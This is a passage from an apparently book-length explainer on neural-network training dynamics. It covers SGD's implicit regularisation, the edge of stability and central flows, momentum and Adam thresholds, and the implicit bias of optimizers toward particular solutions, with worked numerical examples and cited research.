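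The last row shows how much the result depends on shuffling. With shuffling, a step on one example guarantees that the next step in that epoch uses the other. Independent draws remove this link, and the average settles exactly at the stated minimum. Smith and colleagues analysed shuffled data because practitioners normally shuffle, but their result describes programs that go through the same data repeatedly. Training a language model in one pass is closer to drawing fresh examples, so the average shift may be absent there. The noise can still shift the average in another way if the loss curves more on one side of the minimum than on the other.

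The minimum does not always move when examples disagree. In the earlier case of "tea" and "coffee", where the parameters are the two words' scores, the penalty is also lowest when the model gives "tea" its true probability of 0.7. The stated and modified losses have the same minimum here because both examples have the same curvature. They also share a global minimum in a network large enough to fit every training example exactly, because all the minibatch gradients are zero at that minimum.

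Smith and colleagues also split the penalty into the full-batch penalty, (η/4)‖∇L‖², and a noise term, η/4 times the average squared gradient noise. The noise term is inversely proportional to the batch size, so when it dominates, the strength of the penalty depends on the ratio of learning rate to batch size. This fits practitioners' existing rule of doubling the learning rate when doubling the batch size.

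### Tests on image classification

Smith and colleagues then asked whether this penalty explains why moderately large learning rates often give higher test accuracy than small ones, even when the small ones reach a lower training loss. They trained a small image-recognition network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, for 6,400 epochs. They used minibatches of 32 images, a constant learning rate and no momentum.

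On the stated loss, the best learning rate for test accuracy was 2⁻⁶, 16 times the best rate for training accuracy. A second set of runs kept the learning rate at 2⁻⁹, where the implicit penalty is weak, and added the penalty to the loss with an adjustable coefficient λ in place of the learning rate η. If large steps help because of the penalty, the best λ should match the best learning rate for test accuracy on the stated loss, and it did, at 2⁻⁶. With the penalty in the loss at that strength, the best learning rates for training and test accuracy were both 2⁻⁸.

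The match is impressive for a theory with no constant to tune. The reported settings are all powers of two, though, so the match may be accurate only to within a factor of two. Each reported accuracy is also the average of the best five of seven runs, using each run's highest test accuracy at any point in training.

A second experiment tested whether the benefit comes from the penalty or from the amount of random noise in the updates. Smith and colleagues trained a larger network, taking n small steps on each minibatch. To a first approximation, n steps of size η/n produce the same total movement and noise as one step of size η, but the penalty is n times weaker because the steps are smaller. If noise were responsible, reusing each minibatch should have made little difference. Over 400 epochs, the best test accuracy fell from 93.5% with one step per minibatch to 88.8% with 16, even though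 the second network received 16 times as many updates. Tuning the learning rate and the number of epochs separately for each n did not close the gap.

This is good evidence against the noise explanation, at least for this network and dataset. It is weaker evidence for the penalty, because larger steps also keep training out of strongly curved regions. Gradient descent becomes unstable where the loss curves too strongly for the step size. Smith and colleagues observe that training with fewer steps per minibatch stayed stable at larger step sizes, which let it reach higher accuracy.

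### Where the approximation breaks down

The derivation for SGD drops terms that involve the cube of mη, the learning rate times the number of minibatches in an epoch. In the two-example case, mη is 0.2, and the modified loss predicts a shift of 0.033, while the actual shift is 0.041. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, or about 1,560 minibatches of 32. At the best learning rate, mη is about 24, and the proof does not guarantee that the neglected terms are small. Smith and colleagues call neglecting them an extreme assumption, but add that earlier theories made stronger ones.

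The result also describes only the average path. With η at 0.1, the two fixed orders in the table settle at −0.622 and −0.459, each about 0.08 from the average, which is twice the shift that the theory explains. Going through the data in one order and then in reverse removes most of this spread, leaving −0.522 or −0.559 depending on which order comes first, but ordinary training doesn't do this. The only comparable result for a single step is local. According to *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023), each step follows smooth descent on the current minibatch's loss plus that minibatch's own squared-gradient penalty, so the modified loss changes with each minibatch.

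At larger step sizes, modifying the loss fails for a more basic reason. On a bowl of curvature c, a step of size η multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηc. When ηc is between 1 and 2, this factor is negative, and the steps land on alternate sides of the minimum while closing in on it. Smooth descent in one parameter never crosses a minimum, so no modified loss can reproduce the alternation, however many correction terms it has. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (Rosca, 2023) lets the smooth path take complex values, which reproduces gradient descent exactly on bowl-shaped losses.

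Once ηc is above 2, the alternating steps grow, and networks regularly reach this point. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) trained a small image network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images by full-batch gradient descent with η at 0.01, and compared the run with smooth descent on the stated and modified losses. In the early, stable phase, smooth descent on the stated loss was already close to the real run, and the modified loss was closer. After the largest curvature reached 2/η, which is 200 here, both smooth paths drifted far from the real one. Cohen and colleagues conclude that most of the difference between gradient descent and smooth descent comes from this later phase, in which oscillation across the steepest direction lowers the curvature and so keeps the run from diverging. For full-batch descent, the modified loss therefore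 makes a small correction in the stable phase but does not account for the larger difference that follows.

Their work also raises a problem for tests that write the penalty into the loss, because a penalised update becomes unstable at a lower curvature than an ordinary one. In one of their runs with η at 0.01, an explicit penalty meant to imitate a learning rate of 0.04 held the largest curvature near 78 instead of 200. Barrett and Dherin had found that an explicit penalty raised the CIFAR-10 test accuracy of a standard network by more than 12%, but the lower curvature may have caused the gain, rather than the penalty itself. The first experiment by Smith and colleagues has the same problem. Cohen and colleagues' formula for full-batch descent on a bowl gives a curvature limit of 1,024 for ordinary training at a rate of 2⁻⁹, about 304 when a penalty with λ at 2⁻⁶ is added, and 128 for ordinary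 training at the large rate. So both of the settings that did well also had lower limits on curvature than ordinary training at the small rate.

### Momentum, Adam and other training tricks

Real training runs rarely use plain SGD, and the correction depends on the optimizer. *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2026) derives the modified loss for SGD with momentum, where β is the fraction of the last move that each step repeats. Momentum adds a penalty on the squared gradient, with a coefficient close to ηβ/(2(1 − β)²), and a second penalty on the gradient noise. At the common value of β = 0.9, the first coefficient is 45η. This momentum also makes the average movement ten times as long, but plain gradient descent with steps of that length would have a coefficient of only 2.5η. So momentum strengthens the penalty much more than it lengthens the steps. Cohen and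 colleagues allow that the effect may matter with momentum even if it is negligible without it.

Adam may reverse plain gradient descent's preference for gentle slopes. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) finds a correction that involves the sum of the absolute slopes instead of the sum of their squares. Depending on Adam's settings and the stage of training, the correction either penalises this sum or, more typically, works against reducing it. The result for plain gradient descent therefore does not automatically carry over to the optimizers that train language models.

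When nobody can derive the modified loss, it may be possible to estimate it. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) treat the difference between the actual updates and the loss gradient as evidence of a hidden penalty. They choose a form for the penalty, such as a multiple of the squared weights, and fit the multiple that best accounts for the difference. As a check, they tested whether the method recovers Barrett and Dherin's coefficient from real gradient-descent steps, and they report that it can recover penalties that theory predicts.

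The hidden penalty is also known for early stopping. If the one-weight network starts at 0 and trains with η = 0.1, its weight after three steps is 2.352, the same as if it had trained to convergence with weight decay of strength 1.10. After ten steps the equivalent strength is only 0.024, so the hidden penalty weakens as training continues. Rudoler and colleagues recovered this kind of penalty in a ten-weight version by pooling models trained on different datasets.

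They had less success with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen hidden units during training. For linear models, theorists had shown that dropout acts like an L2 penalty that adapts to the data. In deeper networks trained on MNIST, the best-fitting single L2 penalty accounted for little of the gradient that remained at the end of training. Networks retrained with this penalty in place of dropout did not match the test performance of the originals. A more complicated penalty might do better, but there may be no simple function that describes what dropout makes the network minimise.

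### When the learning rate falls

Both modified losses contain η, so the function that describes a run changes whenever the schedule lowers the learning rate. In the two-example case, lowering η from 0.1 to 0.01 brings the average resting point from −0.541 back to −0.504. The GPT-2 run described earlier ended with a learning rate of zero, so any correction proportional to η had disappeared by the end.

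Barrett and Dherin suggest that a learning rate schedule changes the balance between regularization and optimization during training. Large early steps move the network towards gently sloping regions, and small late steps let it settle into a nearby minimum. Smith and colleagues also note a widespread view that the benefit of large learning rates comes early in training, when popular schedules hold the rate roughly constant for several epochs. The penalty can then influence the final network even though it has disappeared by the end of training.

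The distortions from clipping and weight decay remain as the learning rate shrinks. On the answers 0, 0 and 10, SGD with clipped single-example gradients still ends near 0.5 if the learning rate falls gradually to zero, and weight decay with λ = 1 still holds the one-weight network at 2.4. A smaller learning rate reduces the push from the data and the distortion by the same factor, so the point where they balance does not change.

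## What keeps training stable when the steps are large?

Swings across a bowl-shaped loss grow when the curvature c is above 2/η, because each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηc, which is then below −1. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the threshold with a bowl whose curvature is 20 in one direction and 1 in the other. With η at 0.09, 2/η is about 22. Each step multiplies the distances in the two directions by −0.8 and 0.91, so both shrink. With η at 0.11, 2/η is about 18 and the factors are −1.2 and 0.89. After 20 steps, the distance in the shallow direction has fallen to a tenth of its starting value, but the distance in the steep direction has grown 38-fold.

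Rosenblueth and colleagues warned about this kind of failure in 1943, writing that continuous feedback leads to very clumsy behaviour if the damping is inadequate. They imagined a machine steering towards a moving light. If it overshoots badly, it receives an even stronger signal to turn back, overshoots by more, and misses the goal after a series of growing swings. They saw the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. In the steep direction of the bowl, the gradient likewise always points towards the bottom, but with η at 0.11 each step is 2.2 times as long as the remaining distance.

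The traditional advice is to keep the step size η below 2 divided by the sharpness. The sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most.

### Networks reach the threshold and stay there

Cohen, Kaur and their co-authors trained networks by full-batch gradient descent and measured the sharpness during training. While it was below 2/η it almost always rose, which they call progressive sharpening. Once it reached 2/η it stayed at or slightly above that value. The loss then rose and fell over short stretches but kept falling over long ones. They named this regime the edge of stability, and found it in many kinds of image network and in a Transformer (the design behind today's language models) trained on text. With cross-entropy loss, the sharpness usually drops again at the end of training.

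Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023) describe a typical run in *Self-Stabilization*. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.02, so 2/η was 100. The run became unstable after about 2,200 steps, and the sharpness then hovered near 100.

A smaller η can avoid the threshold, but it makes training very slow. When Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG, a standard image network, along the path of smooth descent, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying stable along this path would require η below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With η at 0.16, training took 329 steps, even though 2/η was only 12.5.

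They also checked that the learning rate was holding the sharpness down. They trained a network with 2/η at 200 until it reached the edge, then cut η at step 6,000 so that 2/η became 300. The sharpness began to rise at once and stopped only when the run was back at the edge. Lowering η during training therefore raises the ceiling on sharpness.

### How overshooting lowers the curvature

On a perfectly quadratic bowl, the swings would keep growing. The two-weight network from the discussion of backpropagation shows why a network can escape this growth. Its output is 2w₁w₂ and the right answer is 6, so any two weights whose product is 3 fit perfectly. The sharpness at these solutions is 4(w₁² + w₂²), which is 40 for weights of 1 and 3, and 24 for the flattest solution, where both weights are about 1.73.

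Suppose η is 0.07, so that 2/η is about 28.6, and the weights start at 1 and 2.9, close to the sharp solution. The error starts at 0.2 and then goes through −0.33, 0.56, −0.91, 1.55, −2.34, 3.85, −3.79 and 4.83. It drops to −0.22 at the next step and then shrinks toward zero. The weights end at about 1.51 and 1.99, which also fit perfectly, and the sharpness there is about 24.9, below 2/η.

Each step multiplies w₁² − w₂² by 1 − (2ηe)², where η is the step size and e is the error, so swings of this size make the two weights more equal. Among solutions with zero error, those with more equal weights are less sharp. The swings continue until the solution is flat enough to be stable at that step size.

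Researchers call a jump like this a catapult. One catapult is enough here, because nothing makes the sharpness rise again once the error is gone. In a larger network that is still learning, the sharpness rises again, and Cohen, Kaur and their co-authors suggest that the edge of stability may be an endless series of tiny catapults.

### The four stages

Damian and colleagues worked out this cycle for losses in general. A made-up loss with two parameters is enough to derive their equations:

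L = ½sx² − s.

The loss forms a valley, where the parameter x is the position across it and s is the position along it. The curvature across the valley equals s, so the valley narrows as s grows. On the valley floor, where x = 0, the loss is −s, so going downhill leads into the narrower part, which is progressive sharpening.

The slope of the loss is sx across the valley and ½x² − 1 along it. One step therefore changes x to (1 − ηs)x and s to s + η(1 − x²/2). If y is the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η, then s is 2/η + y, and the first factor becomes −(1 + ηy). Damian and colleagues' general equations have the same form:

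x → −(1 + ηy)x

y → y + η(α − βx²/2).

Here x is the oscillation along the steepest direction, no longer a network's input. α is how fast ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β is how strongly the oscillation pushes it back down. This β is unrelated to the β of momentum. In the valley, α and β are both 1. When x is 1, y rises by 0.5η per step, and when x is 2, it falls by η per step.

The x² appears because the valley has two walls. The slope across the valley has opposite signs on the two walls, so it roughly cancels over two steps. The slope along the valley is the same on both walls, because at the same distance from the floor, the loss is higher where the valley is narrower. This slope pushes the parameters back towards the wide part from either wall.

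The table shows one cycle of the smooth version of the equations with α = β = 1. The cycle passes through x = 0.5 when the sharpness is at the threshold.

| Stage | Size of the oscillation x | Sharpness above threshold, y |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Progressive sharpening | Shrinks from 1.41 to 0.5 | Rises from −1.10 to 0 |
| 2. Blow-up | Grows from 0.5 to 1.41 | Rises from 0 to 1.10 |
| 3. Self-stabilization | Grows from 1.41 to 2.62 | Falls from 1.10 to 0 |
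| 4. Return to stability | Shrinks from 2.62 to 1.41 | Falls from 0 to −1.10 |

The sharpness overshoots because the oscillation takes time to grow. If the oscillation is only 0.1 when the sharpness crosses the threshold, the sharpness climbs 2.07 above the threshold before falling. Damian and colleagues note that a change of variables turns the smooth equations into a standard model of predators and prey, in which the predators multiply while prey is plentiful and then reduce its numbers.

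They call this a negative feedback loop, and it has the parts that the 1943 definition requires. When the sharpness moves away from 2/η, the oscillation changes in a way that pushes the sharpness back. The comparison happens in the factor 1 − ηs, which makes the oscillation grow when the sharpness is above 2/η and shrink when it is below, even though no code measures the sharpness. The reference value, 2/η, depends only on the learning rate and not on the loss. This does not settle whether such a value counts as a goal.

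Gradient descent with a large step size contains two feedback loops. The first reduces the error, but its corrections are too strong along the steepest direction, which is the fault Rosenblueth and colleagues described. The second limits this overcorrection by moving the parameters to where the same corrections are no longer too strong.

### Training as if under a constraint

Damian and colleagues conclude that gradient descent at the edge behaves as if it were minimising L(θ) subject to the sharpness being at most 2/η. They compare it with a path that takes an ordinary gradient step and then moves to the nearest point that meets this limit. To a good approximation, that move removes the part of the step that would raise the sharpness. Suppose an ordinary step would move 3 units in the direction that raises sharpness fastest and 4 units at right angles to it. At the edge, only the 4-unit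 part remains, so the loss falls at a rate proportional to 4² = 16 instead of 3² + 4² = 25.

The training loss is uneven because the real run swings around the constrained path. At a distance x from that path, the loss is higher by about x²/η, so it spikes when the oscillation is large. The loss along the constrained path falls steadily.

The limit can keep a run from ever minimising the stated loss. With η at 0.1, the limit 2/η is 20, but every perfect solution of the two-weight network has a sharpness of at least 24. If both weights start at 0.5, they end up alternating between about 1.97 and 1.27, so the output alternates between 7.8 and 3.2 and the stated loss never reaches its minimum of zero. Larger networks usually have many more solutions, and some of those may be below the limit.

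The theorem behind the result covers a limited stretch of training and assumes that α is positive, only one direction has reached the threshold, and the higher derivatives of the loss are well behaved. Damian and colleagues checked the predictions on two small image networks and a small Transformer, where the real run stayed close to the constrained path throughout training. They had to generalise the equations for some other runs, especially with logistic loss. They did not prove that training ends at a solution of the constrained problem.

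### The averaged path

More often, several directions reach the threshold. Their oscillations then interact, and the details can become chaotic. In later work, Cohen and colleagues therefore stopped trying to follow each swing and looked for the smooth path that the parameters take on average, which they call the central flow.

Their derivation for one direction is short. The parameters swing from side to side, so the average of x is zero, but the average of x² is not. Averaging the gradient over the swings gives

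∇L + ½σ²∇S,

where S is the sharpness and σ² is the average of x². The averaged path therefore goes downhill on the loss with an added push towards lower sharpness. Only one value of σ² keeps the sharpness exactly at 2/η, and it equals 2α/β. In the valley this is 2, so the average oscillation is about 1.41, the value at which y neither rises nor falls. When no direction is at the threshold, σ² is zero and the central flow is ordinary smooth descent.

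In tests on six kinds of network, including convolutional networks and Transformers, the central flow followed the parameters over long stretches of real training, even where smooth descent and the modified loss fail. It also predicted the size of the oscillations, and therefore the smoothed loss curve. In one run with η at 0.01, the curvature along one direction reached the threshold of 200 at about step 2,900, and along a second at about step 3,600. The central flow continued to track the run.

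The central flow separates two effects of the learning rate. A larger η moves the parameters faster, and it also confines them to a smaller, flatter region, which changes the path they take.

The predictions get worse as η grows, on networks with abrupt changes of slope, and with cross-entropy loss, which language models use. Computing a central flow is practical only for small networks, and the derivation was informal. In *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, Berthier (2026) gives a setting in which the central flow is the limit of gradient descent. The loss there forms a steep valley with a gentle slope of size ε along it. The parameters cross the valley at every step, the sharpness cycles over roughly 1/√ε steps, and the parameters move along the valley over roughly 1/ε steps. If ε is 0.0001, these are about 100 and 10,000 steps, far enough apart to average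 over the faster motions.

Berthier describes his results as conjectures with strong supporting evidence, since his method doesn't bound the errors. He also notes that the prediction fails in some artificial cases, such as the valley ½sx² − s, where a run that starts with x at exactly 0 never begins to oscillate and its sharpness rises without limit. *Edge Flow* (2026) proposes an alternative smooth model in which the oscillation lags behind the sharpness. This model reproduces the first overshoot and the shrinking swings that follow. The central flow leaves these out because it holds the sharpness at exactly 2/η.

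### Optimizers that adjust their own steps

Polyak's momentum raises the threshold to (2 + 2β)/η, where β is now the momentum setting. At β = 0.9 the threshold is 3.8/η, and Cohen, Kaur and their co-authors found that the sharpness rose to this value and levelled off. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) describes such adjusted thresholds in control engineers' terms, as the gain at which a feedback loop containing the optimizer becomes unstable.

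Adaptive optimizers such as Adam also change their step sizes during training. Cohen and colleagues analysed RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. They started with a simplified version that has a single step size, η/√ν, where ν is a running average of the gradient's squared length. Oscillation makes the gradient larger, which raises ν and lowers the step size. The feedback loop can therefore restore stability by lowering either the sharpness or the step size.

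On average, the step size settles at 2/S, the largest stable step at the current sharpness S, whatever the learning rate η is. The learning rate affects only the strength of the push towards flatter regions. A higher η often slows progress at first, because more of the movement goes into lowering the sharpness. Later it tends to speed progress up, because flatter regions allow larger steps (0.04 at a sharpness of 50, compared with 0.02 at 100). When the researchers removed the push from their equations, the path led into sharper regions, the steps shrank, and training was slower in the long run.

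Full RMSProp, which gives each parameter its own step size, showed the same benefit. These optimizers hold steady the sharpness rescaled by the step sizes. Unlike plain gradient descent, they put no fixed ceiling on the unscaled sharpness. For full-batch Adam at its usual settings, *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) gives a threshold of about 38/η for this rescaled sharpness. This is ten times the 3.8/η for Polyak's momentum, because Adam gives each new gradient a weight of only 0.1.

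### With minibatches

Practical training uses minibatches, and there the sharpness does not always settle. Experiments have long shown that it stays lower with larger learning rates and with smaller batches. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, offer an explanation for the batch size. Gradient noise pushes the parameters along the steepest direction at every step, so the oscillation persists even where the sharpness is below 2/η and it would otherwise die out. The oscillation still lowers the sharpness, which comes to rest at about

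2/η − ηβσ²/(4α),

where α and β are again the drive and the restoring strength, and σ² is now the variance of the gradient noise in the steepest direction. If α and β are 1, η is 0.1 and σ² is 40, the sharpness settles near 19 instead of 20. Halving the batch size doubles σ² and so doubles the gap.

Liao and colleagues report that the formula matched the gaps they measured in several kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10. Their proof assumes limited noise and needs the same kind of assumptions as the full-batch theory, including a single direction near the threshold. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026), which tracks both the average and the spread of the parameters, also finds that minibatch noise lowers the level where the sharpness settles, and it recovers the central flow as a limiting case.

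A different quantity, batch sharpness, does settle at 2/η under SGD. Liao and colleagues credit Andreyev and Beneventano with identifying it. Batch sharpness is the curvature of a minibatch's loss along that minibatch's gradient, averaged over minibatches. It makes sense that this quantity settles there because each step follows the gradient of one minibatch, so the curvature of that minibatch's loss determines whether the step overshoots.

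### Why the sharpness rises

All of these theories assume that sharpness rises. If it didn't, α would be zero or negative, and a run that started below the threshold would not be expected to reach it. No one has yet explained why sharpness rises in real networks.

The two-weight network gives some idea of how sharpness changes during training. Its weights have to grow for the output to reach 6. If both start at 0.5 and grow together in tiny steps, the sharpness falls from 11 to 6 and then climbs to 24 as the error disappears. *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (2026) reports the same fall and rise in larger networks and also links the rise to growing weights. But it attributes the early fall to shrinking weights, and the weights in the two-weight network don't shrink.

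*A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves, for a tiny classifier with particular starting weights and step sizes, that the sharpness rises at every step until it passes 2/η. The cause there is instead that some examples move closer to the boundary between the classes, where the logistic loss curves most.

In the larger experiments, sharpening was also weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that there are proofs for deep linear networks, which have no activation functions, but no quantitative explanation yet for realistic networks.

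Sharpness may also rise for a reason specific to SGD. In the solvable model of *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026), uneven noise in the training labels makes sharpness rise under SGD even when the learning rate is vanishingly small. The rise disappears when the same network trains on the full batch.

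## When many solutions fit the data equally well, what picks one?

The limit of 2/η on sharpness excludes some solutions, but a large network usually has many others that fit the training data equally well. They all have the same stated loss, so where a run ends depends on other things, mainly the starting weights, the optimizer and the gradient noise.

The choice of optimizer can determine which solution training reaches, even in a linear model with two weights and one training example. If the inputs are 1 and 2 and the correct output is 5, every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits exactly. Gradient descent changes each weight by the learning rate times the error times that weight's input. The second weight therefore always moves twice as far as the first, and a run that starts from zero ends at (1, 2). Sign descent moves every weight by the same amount at each step, in whichever direction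 lowers the loss. Starting from zero, it raises both weights equally and ends at (5/3, 5/3). Both models have zero loss, and gradient noise can't explain the difference between them because there is only one training example. But for inputs of 1 and 0, the first model outputs 1 and the second outputs 1.67.

### The smallest solution

The result for gradient descent holds generally for linear models with squared error. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) explain why in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*. Each update adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so the weights always equal their starting point plus a combination of those inputs. They can reach only one solution that fits the data perfectly, which is the one closest to the start. If the weights start at zero, this solution has the smallest sum of squared weights. That sum is 5 for (1, 2)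 and about 5.6 for (5/3, 5/3).

Minibatches change the multipliers but not the inputs, and momentum only repeats earlier updates, so a run that starts at zero ends at the same solution with or without them. The learning rate doesn't change that solution either, as long as the run reaches zero loss. The starting point does matter, and gradient descent from (3, 0) ends at (3.4, 0.8).

This also answers a question from the comparison with natural selection, about a network trained only on pairs of equal inputs, such as 2 and 2 with a right answer of 6. Weights of (3, 0) and (0, 3) both fit, but gradient descent from zero ends at (1.5, 1.5), which also fits. For inputs of 2 and 0, these three solutions output 6, 0 and 3 respectively, and nothing in the data supports 3 over the other two.

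The end point of sign descent is smallest by another measure, the size of the largest weight, which is 1.67 compared with 2 for (1, 2). With squared error, however, an optimizer does not always find the solution that is smallest by its own measure. Gunasekar and colleagues ran an optimizer built around a third measure of size on a small problem. Its end point varied with the learning rate, and it missed the smallest solution even when the steps became vanishingly small.

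### The widest margin

Classification works differently because its usual losses have no minimum. If a linear model puts every training example on the correct side of its boundary, doubling all the weights makes its probabilities more confident and lowers the loss. The weights therefore grow without limit, but their direction converges. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that under gradient descent this direction approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples.

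An example's effect on the weight updates shrinks exponentially as its score grows. If the example nearest to the boundary has a score of 10 and another has a score of 20, the nearest one has about 22,000 times the effect. Late in training, the updates therefore come almost entirely from the examples closest to the boundary.

Suppose the training data are one positive example with inputs (1, 2) and one negative example with inputs (−1, −2). Starting from zero, the weights grow in the direction (1, 2) under gradient descent and (1, 1) under sign descent. The gradient descent boundary is 2.24 from each example, and the sign descent boundary is 2.12. Sign descent gives the largest score relative to the largest weight, 3 compared with 2.5 for gradient descent. For a new input of (3, −2), the gradient descent model gives a score of −1 and the sign descent model gives 1, so they put it in opposite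 classes.

For classification, the convenient rule does hold in linear models. Gunasekar and colleagues prove that an optimizer that takes the steepest step by some measure of size ends up maximising the margin by that measure. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends this to two optimizers used for large networks. It covers smooth networks in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c, trained with a decaying learning rate. Adam resembles sign descent there, and its margin is relative to the largest weight. Muon, a newer optimizer, rescales the update to each weight matrix so that it is equally strong in every direction, and its margin is relative to the most that the matrices can stretch their inputs. For these networks, the proofs show only that training leads to points that meet the first-order conditions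 for a maximum margin, which may not be the maximum itself.

Practical details can change these results. The Adam result leaves out the stability constant, a small number that keeps Adam from dividing by zero. Once the gradients shrink below this constant late in training, Adam starts to behave like gradient descent. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) finds that at this crossover a full-batch run still has nearly the largest margin of the kind sign descent maximizes. Batch size matters more than the constant. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam with one example per step reaches the same classifier as gradient descent, while full-batch Adam reaches the sign-descent classifier. Sign descent with momentum reaches the same kind of solution at any batch size. The kind of solution Muon reaches also depends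 on its details, and *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) studies when Muon stops favoring its usual kind.

*From Geometry to Generalization* (2026) points out that such results do not by themselves imply that one optimizer will perform better than another on new data. In the example above, gradient descent's solution classifies (3, −2) correctly only if that input's true label is negative.

### Drift along a set of minima

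Gradient noise can keep the weights moving after the loss has stopped falling. Suppose a model computes ŷ = uv, with its input fixed at 1, and the labels are noisy, half of them 0 and half 2, so they average 1. Every pair with uv = 1 minimises the training loss, including (4, ¼) and (1, 1). Full-batch gradient descent that reaches (4, ¼) stays there.

SGD with one example per step does not stay at any of these minima, because the error on each example is still 1 or −1. The gradient is −v times the error for u and −u times the error for v, so the gradient's mean squared length is u² + v², which is 16.06 at (4, ¼) and 2 at (1, 1). The modified loss from the earlier discussion of finite steps adds a penalty proportional to this quantity, so it is lower at (1, 1).

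*Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations* (Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) derives the drift without that approximation, from the exact rule by which overshooting evened out two weights in the last section. Each step multiplies u² − v² by 1 − η²g², where g is the slope of the loss with respect to the output. With exact labels, the error died away and the gap between u² and v² stopped shrinking, but noisy labels keep bringing g back to about 1 or −1. If η is 0.01, the gap then halves roughly every 7,000 steps. After about 50,000 steps, a run that starts at (4, ¼) is near (1.03, 0.97), apart from some jitter.

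Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained almost the same model in *Learning the identity*, with random inputs and the same learning rate. Each run quickly reached the curve uv = 1, then moved slowly along it to either (1, 1) or (−1, −1), depending on where it started.

This happens only if the noise persists at the minimum. The noise disappears where a model fits every example exactly, as Ziyin, Liu and colleagues (2021) also point out in *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD*. If every label here were exactly 1, the run would stop at (4, ¼).

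### How noise with a zero average produces a steady push

Noise makes the weights drift in a consistent direction along the curve, even though the loss is flat there and the noise averages to zero. Li, Wang and Arora (2021) explain this in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* by separating motion across the valley from motion along it. Across the valley, noise moves the parameters to either side and the gradient pulls them back. These displacements average to zero, but their squares do not. On both walls, the loss slopes down towards the wider part of the valley, as at the edge of stability, so the pushes along the valley add up.

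A typical displacement is proportional to √η, where η is the learning rate. The resulting slope is proportional to the square of the displacement, and therefore to η. The update multiplies this slope by η, so the drift per step is proportional to η², and moving a fixed distance takes on the order of 1/η² steps, or 10,000 if η is 0.01.

Li and colleagues describe how theorists reached this picture in stages. In 2020, Guy Blanc and three colleagues proved that SGD with noisy labels lowers the trace of the curvature matrix near its starting minimum. Their proof covered about η^−1.6 steps, or 1,600 at a learning rate of 0.01, which is too few for the weights to move far when η is small. Alex Damian, Tengyu Ma and Jason Lee then joined many such local analyses. Li and colleagues followed the whole drift over 1/η² steps and allowed noise of any shape.

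Different shapes of noise favour different minima. With label noise, the drift lowers the sum of the curvatures. With noise of equal strength in every parameter, the drift lowers the sum of their logarithms, which is equivalent to lowering their product, and the weights also move randomly along the set of minima. If one minimum has curvatures of 8 and 2 and another has 5 and 4, label noise favours the second because its sum is 9 instead of 10, while equal noise favours the first because its product is 16 instead of 20.

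Li and colleagues also prove that the drift can help a model generalise. They consider a linear model with d coefficients, only κ of which are truly non-zero, and write each coefficient as u² − v². SGD with label noise recovers the true coefficients from almost any starting weights, using a number of examples proportional to κ ln d. Full-batch gradient descent from very large starting weights does much worse. With 1,000 examples and 10,000 coefficients, its error on new data is at least 90% of that of a model that always outputs zero.

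### The dispute over flat minima

These results fit a long-standing view that SGD ends at flat minima, which generalise better because small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. But sharpness often rises during training, as the edge-of-stability results showed. It also depends on the weights a network uses to compute a function, not just on the function. The weights (4, ¼) and (1, 1) give the same output for every input, yet the trace of the curvature matrix is about 16 at the first and 2 at the second. Flatness alone therefore cannot explain why a function generalises if other weights give the same function at a sharper minimum.

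In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (February 2026), Yizhou Xu and three colleagues add that a rise in sharpness during a run does not show that SGD prefers sharpness. If every run ends at a trace of 10, a run that starts at 2 will sharpen and one that starts at 50 will flatten. They argue that the question should be which of the available minima SGD ends at, and conclude that it is the one with the smallest gradient fluctuations. In the model ŷ = uv, this is also the flattest minimum, but the two differ when a network has more than one output.

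The smallest case has one input x, with mean 0 and variance 1, one hidden value ax, and two outputs, b₁ax and b₂ax. The target is x for the first output and 0 for the second, plus noise in each. The stated loss, half the squared error, is lowest when ab₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0, so a can be any non-zero number as long as b₁ = 1/a.

The trace of the curvature matrix at these minima is 2a² + b₁², because a affects the curvature for both output weights. If the noise variances of the two outputs are s₁ and s₂, the mean squared gradient is a²(s₁ + s₂) + b₁²s₁. The trace is lowest at a = 0.84, where it is 2.83. The mean squared gradient depends on the noise, and the table shows where it is lowest.

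| Noise variance, first and second output | a | b₁ | Trace of the curvature matrix | Mean squared gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.84 | 1.19 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 0.01 and 1 | 0.32 | 3.17 | 10.25 | 0.20 |
| 1 and 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 2.01 |

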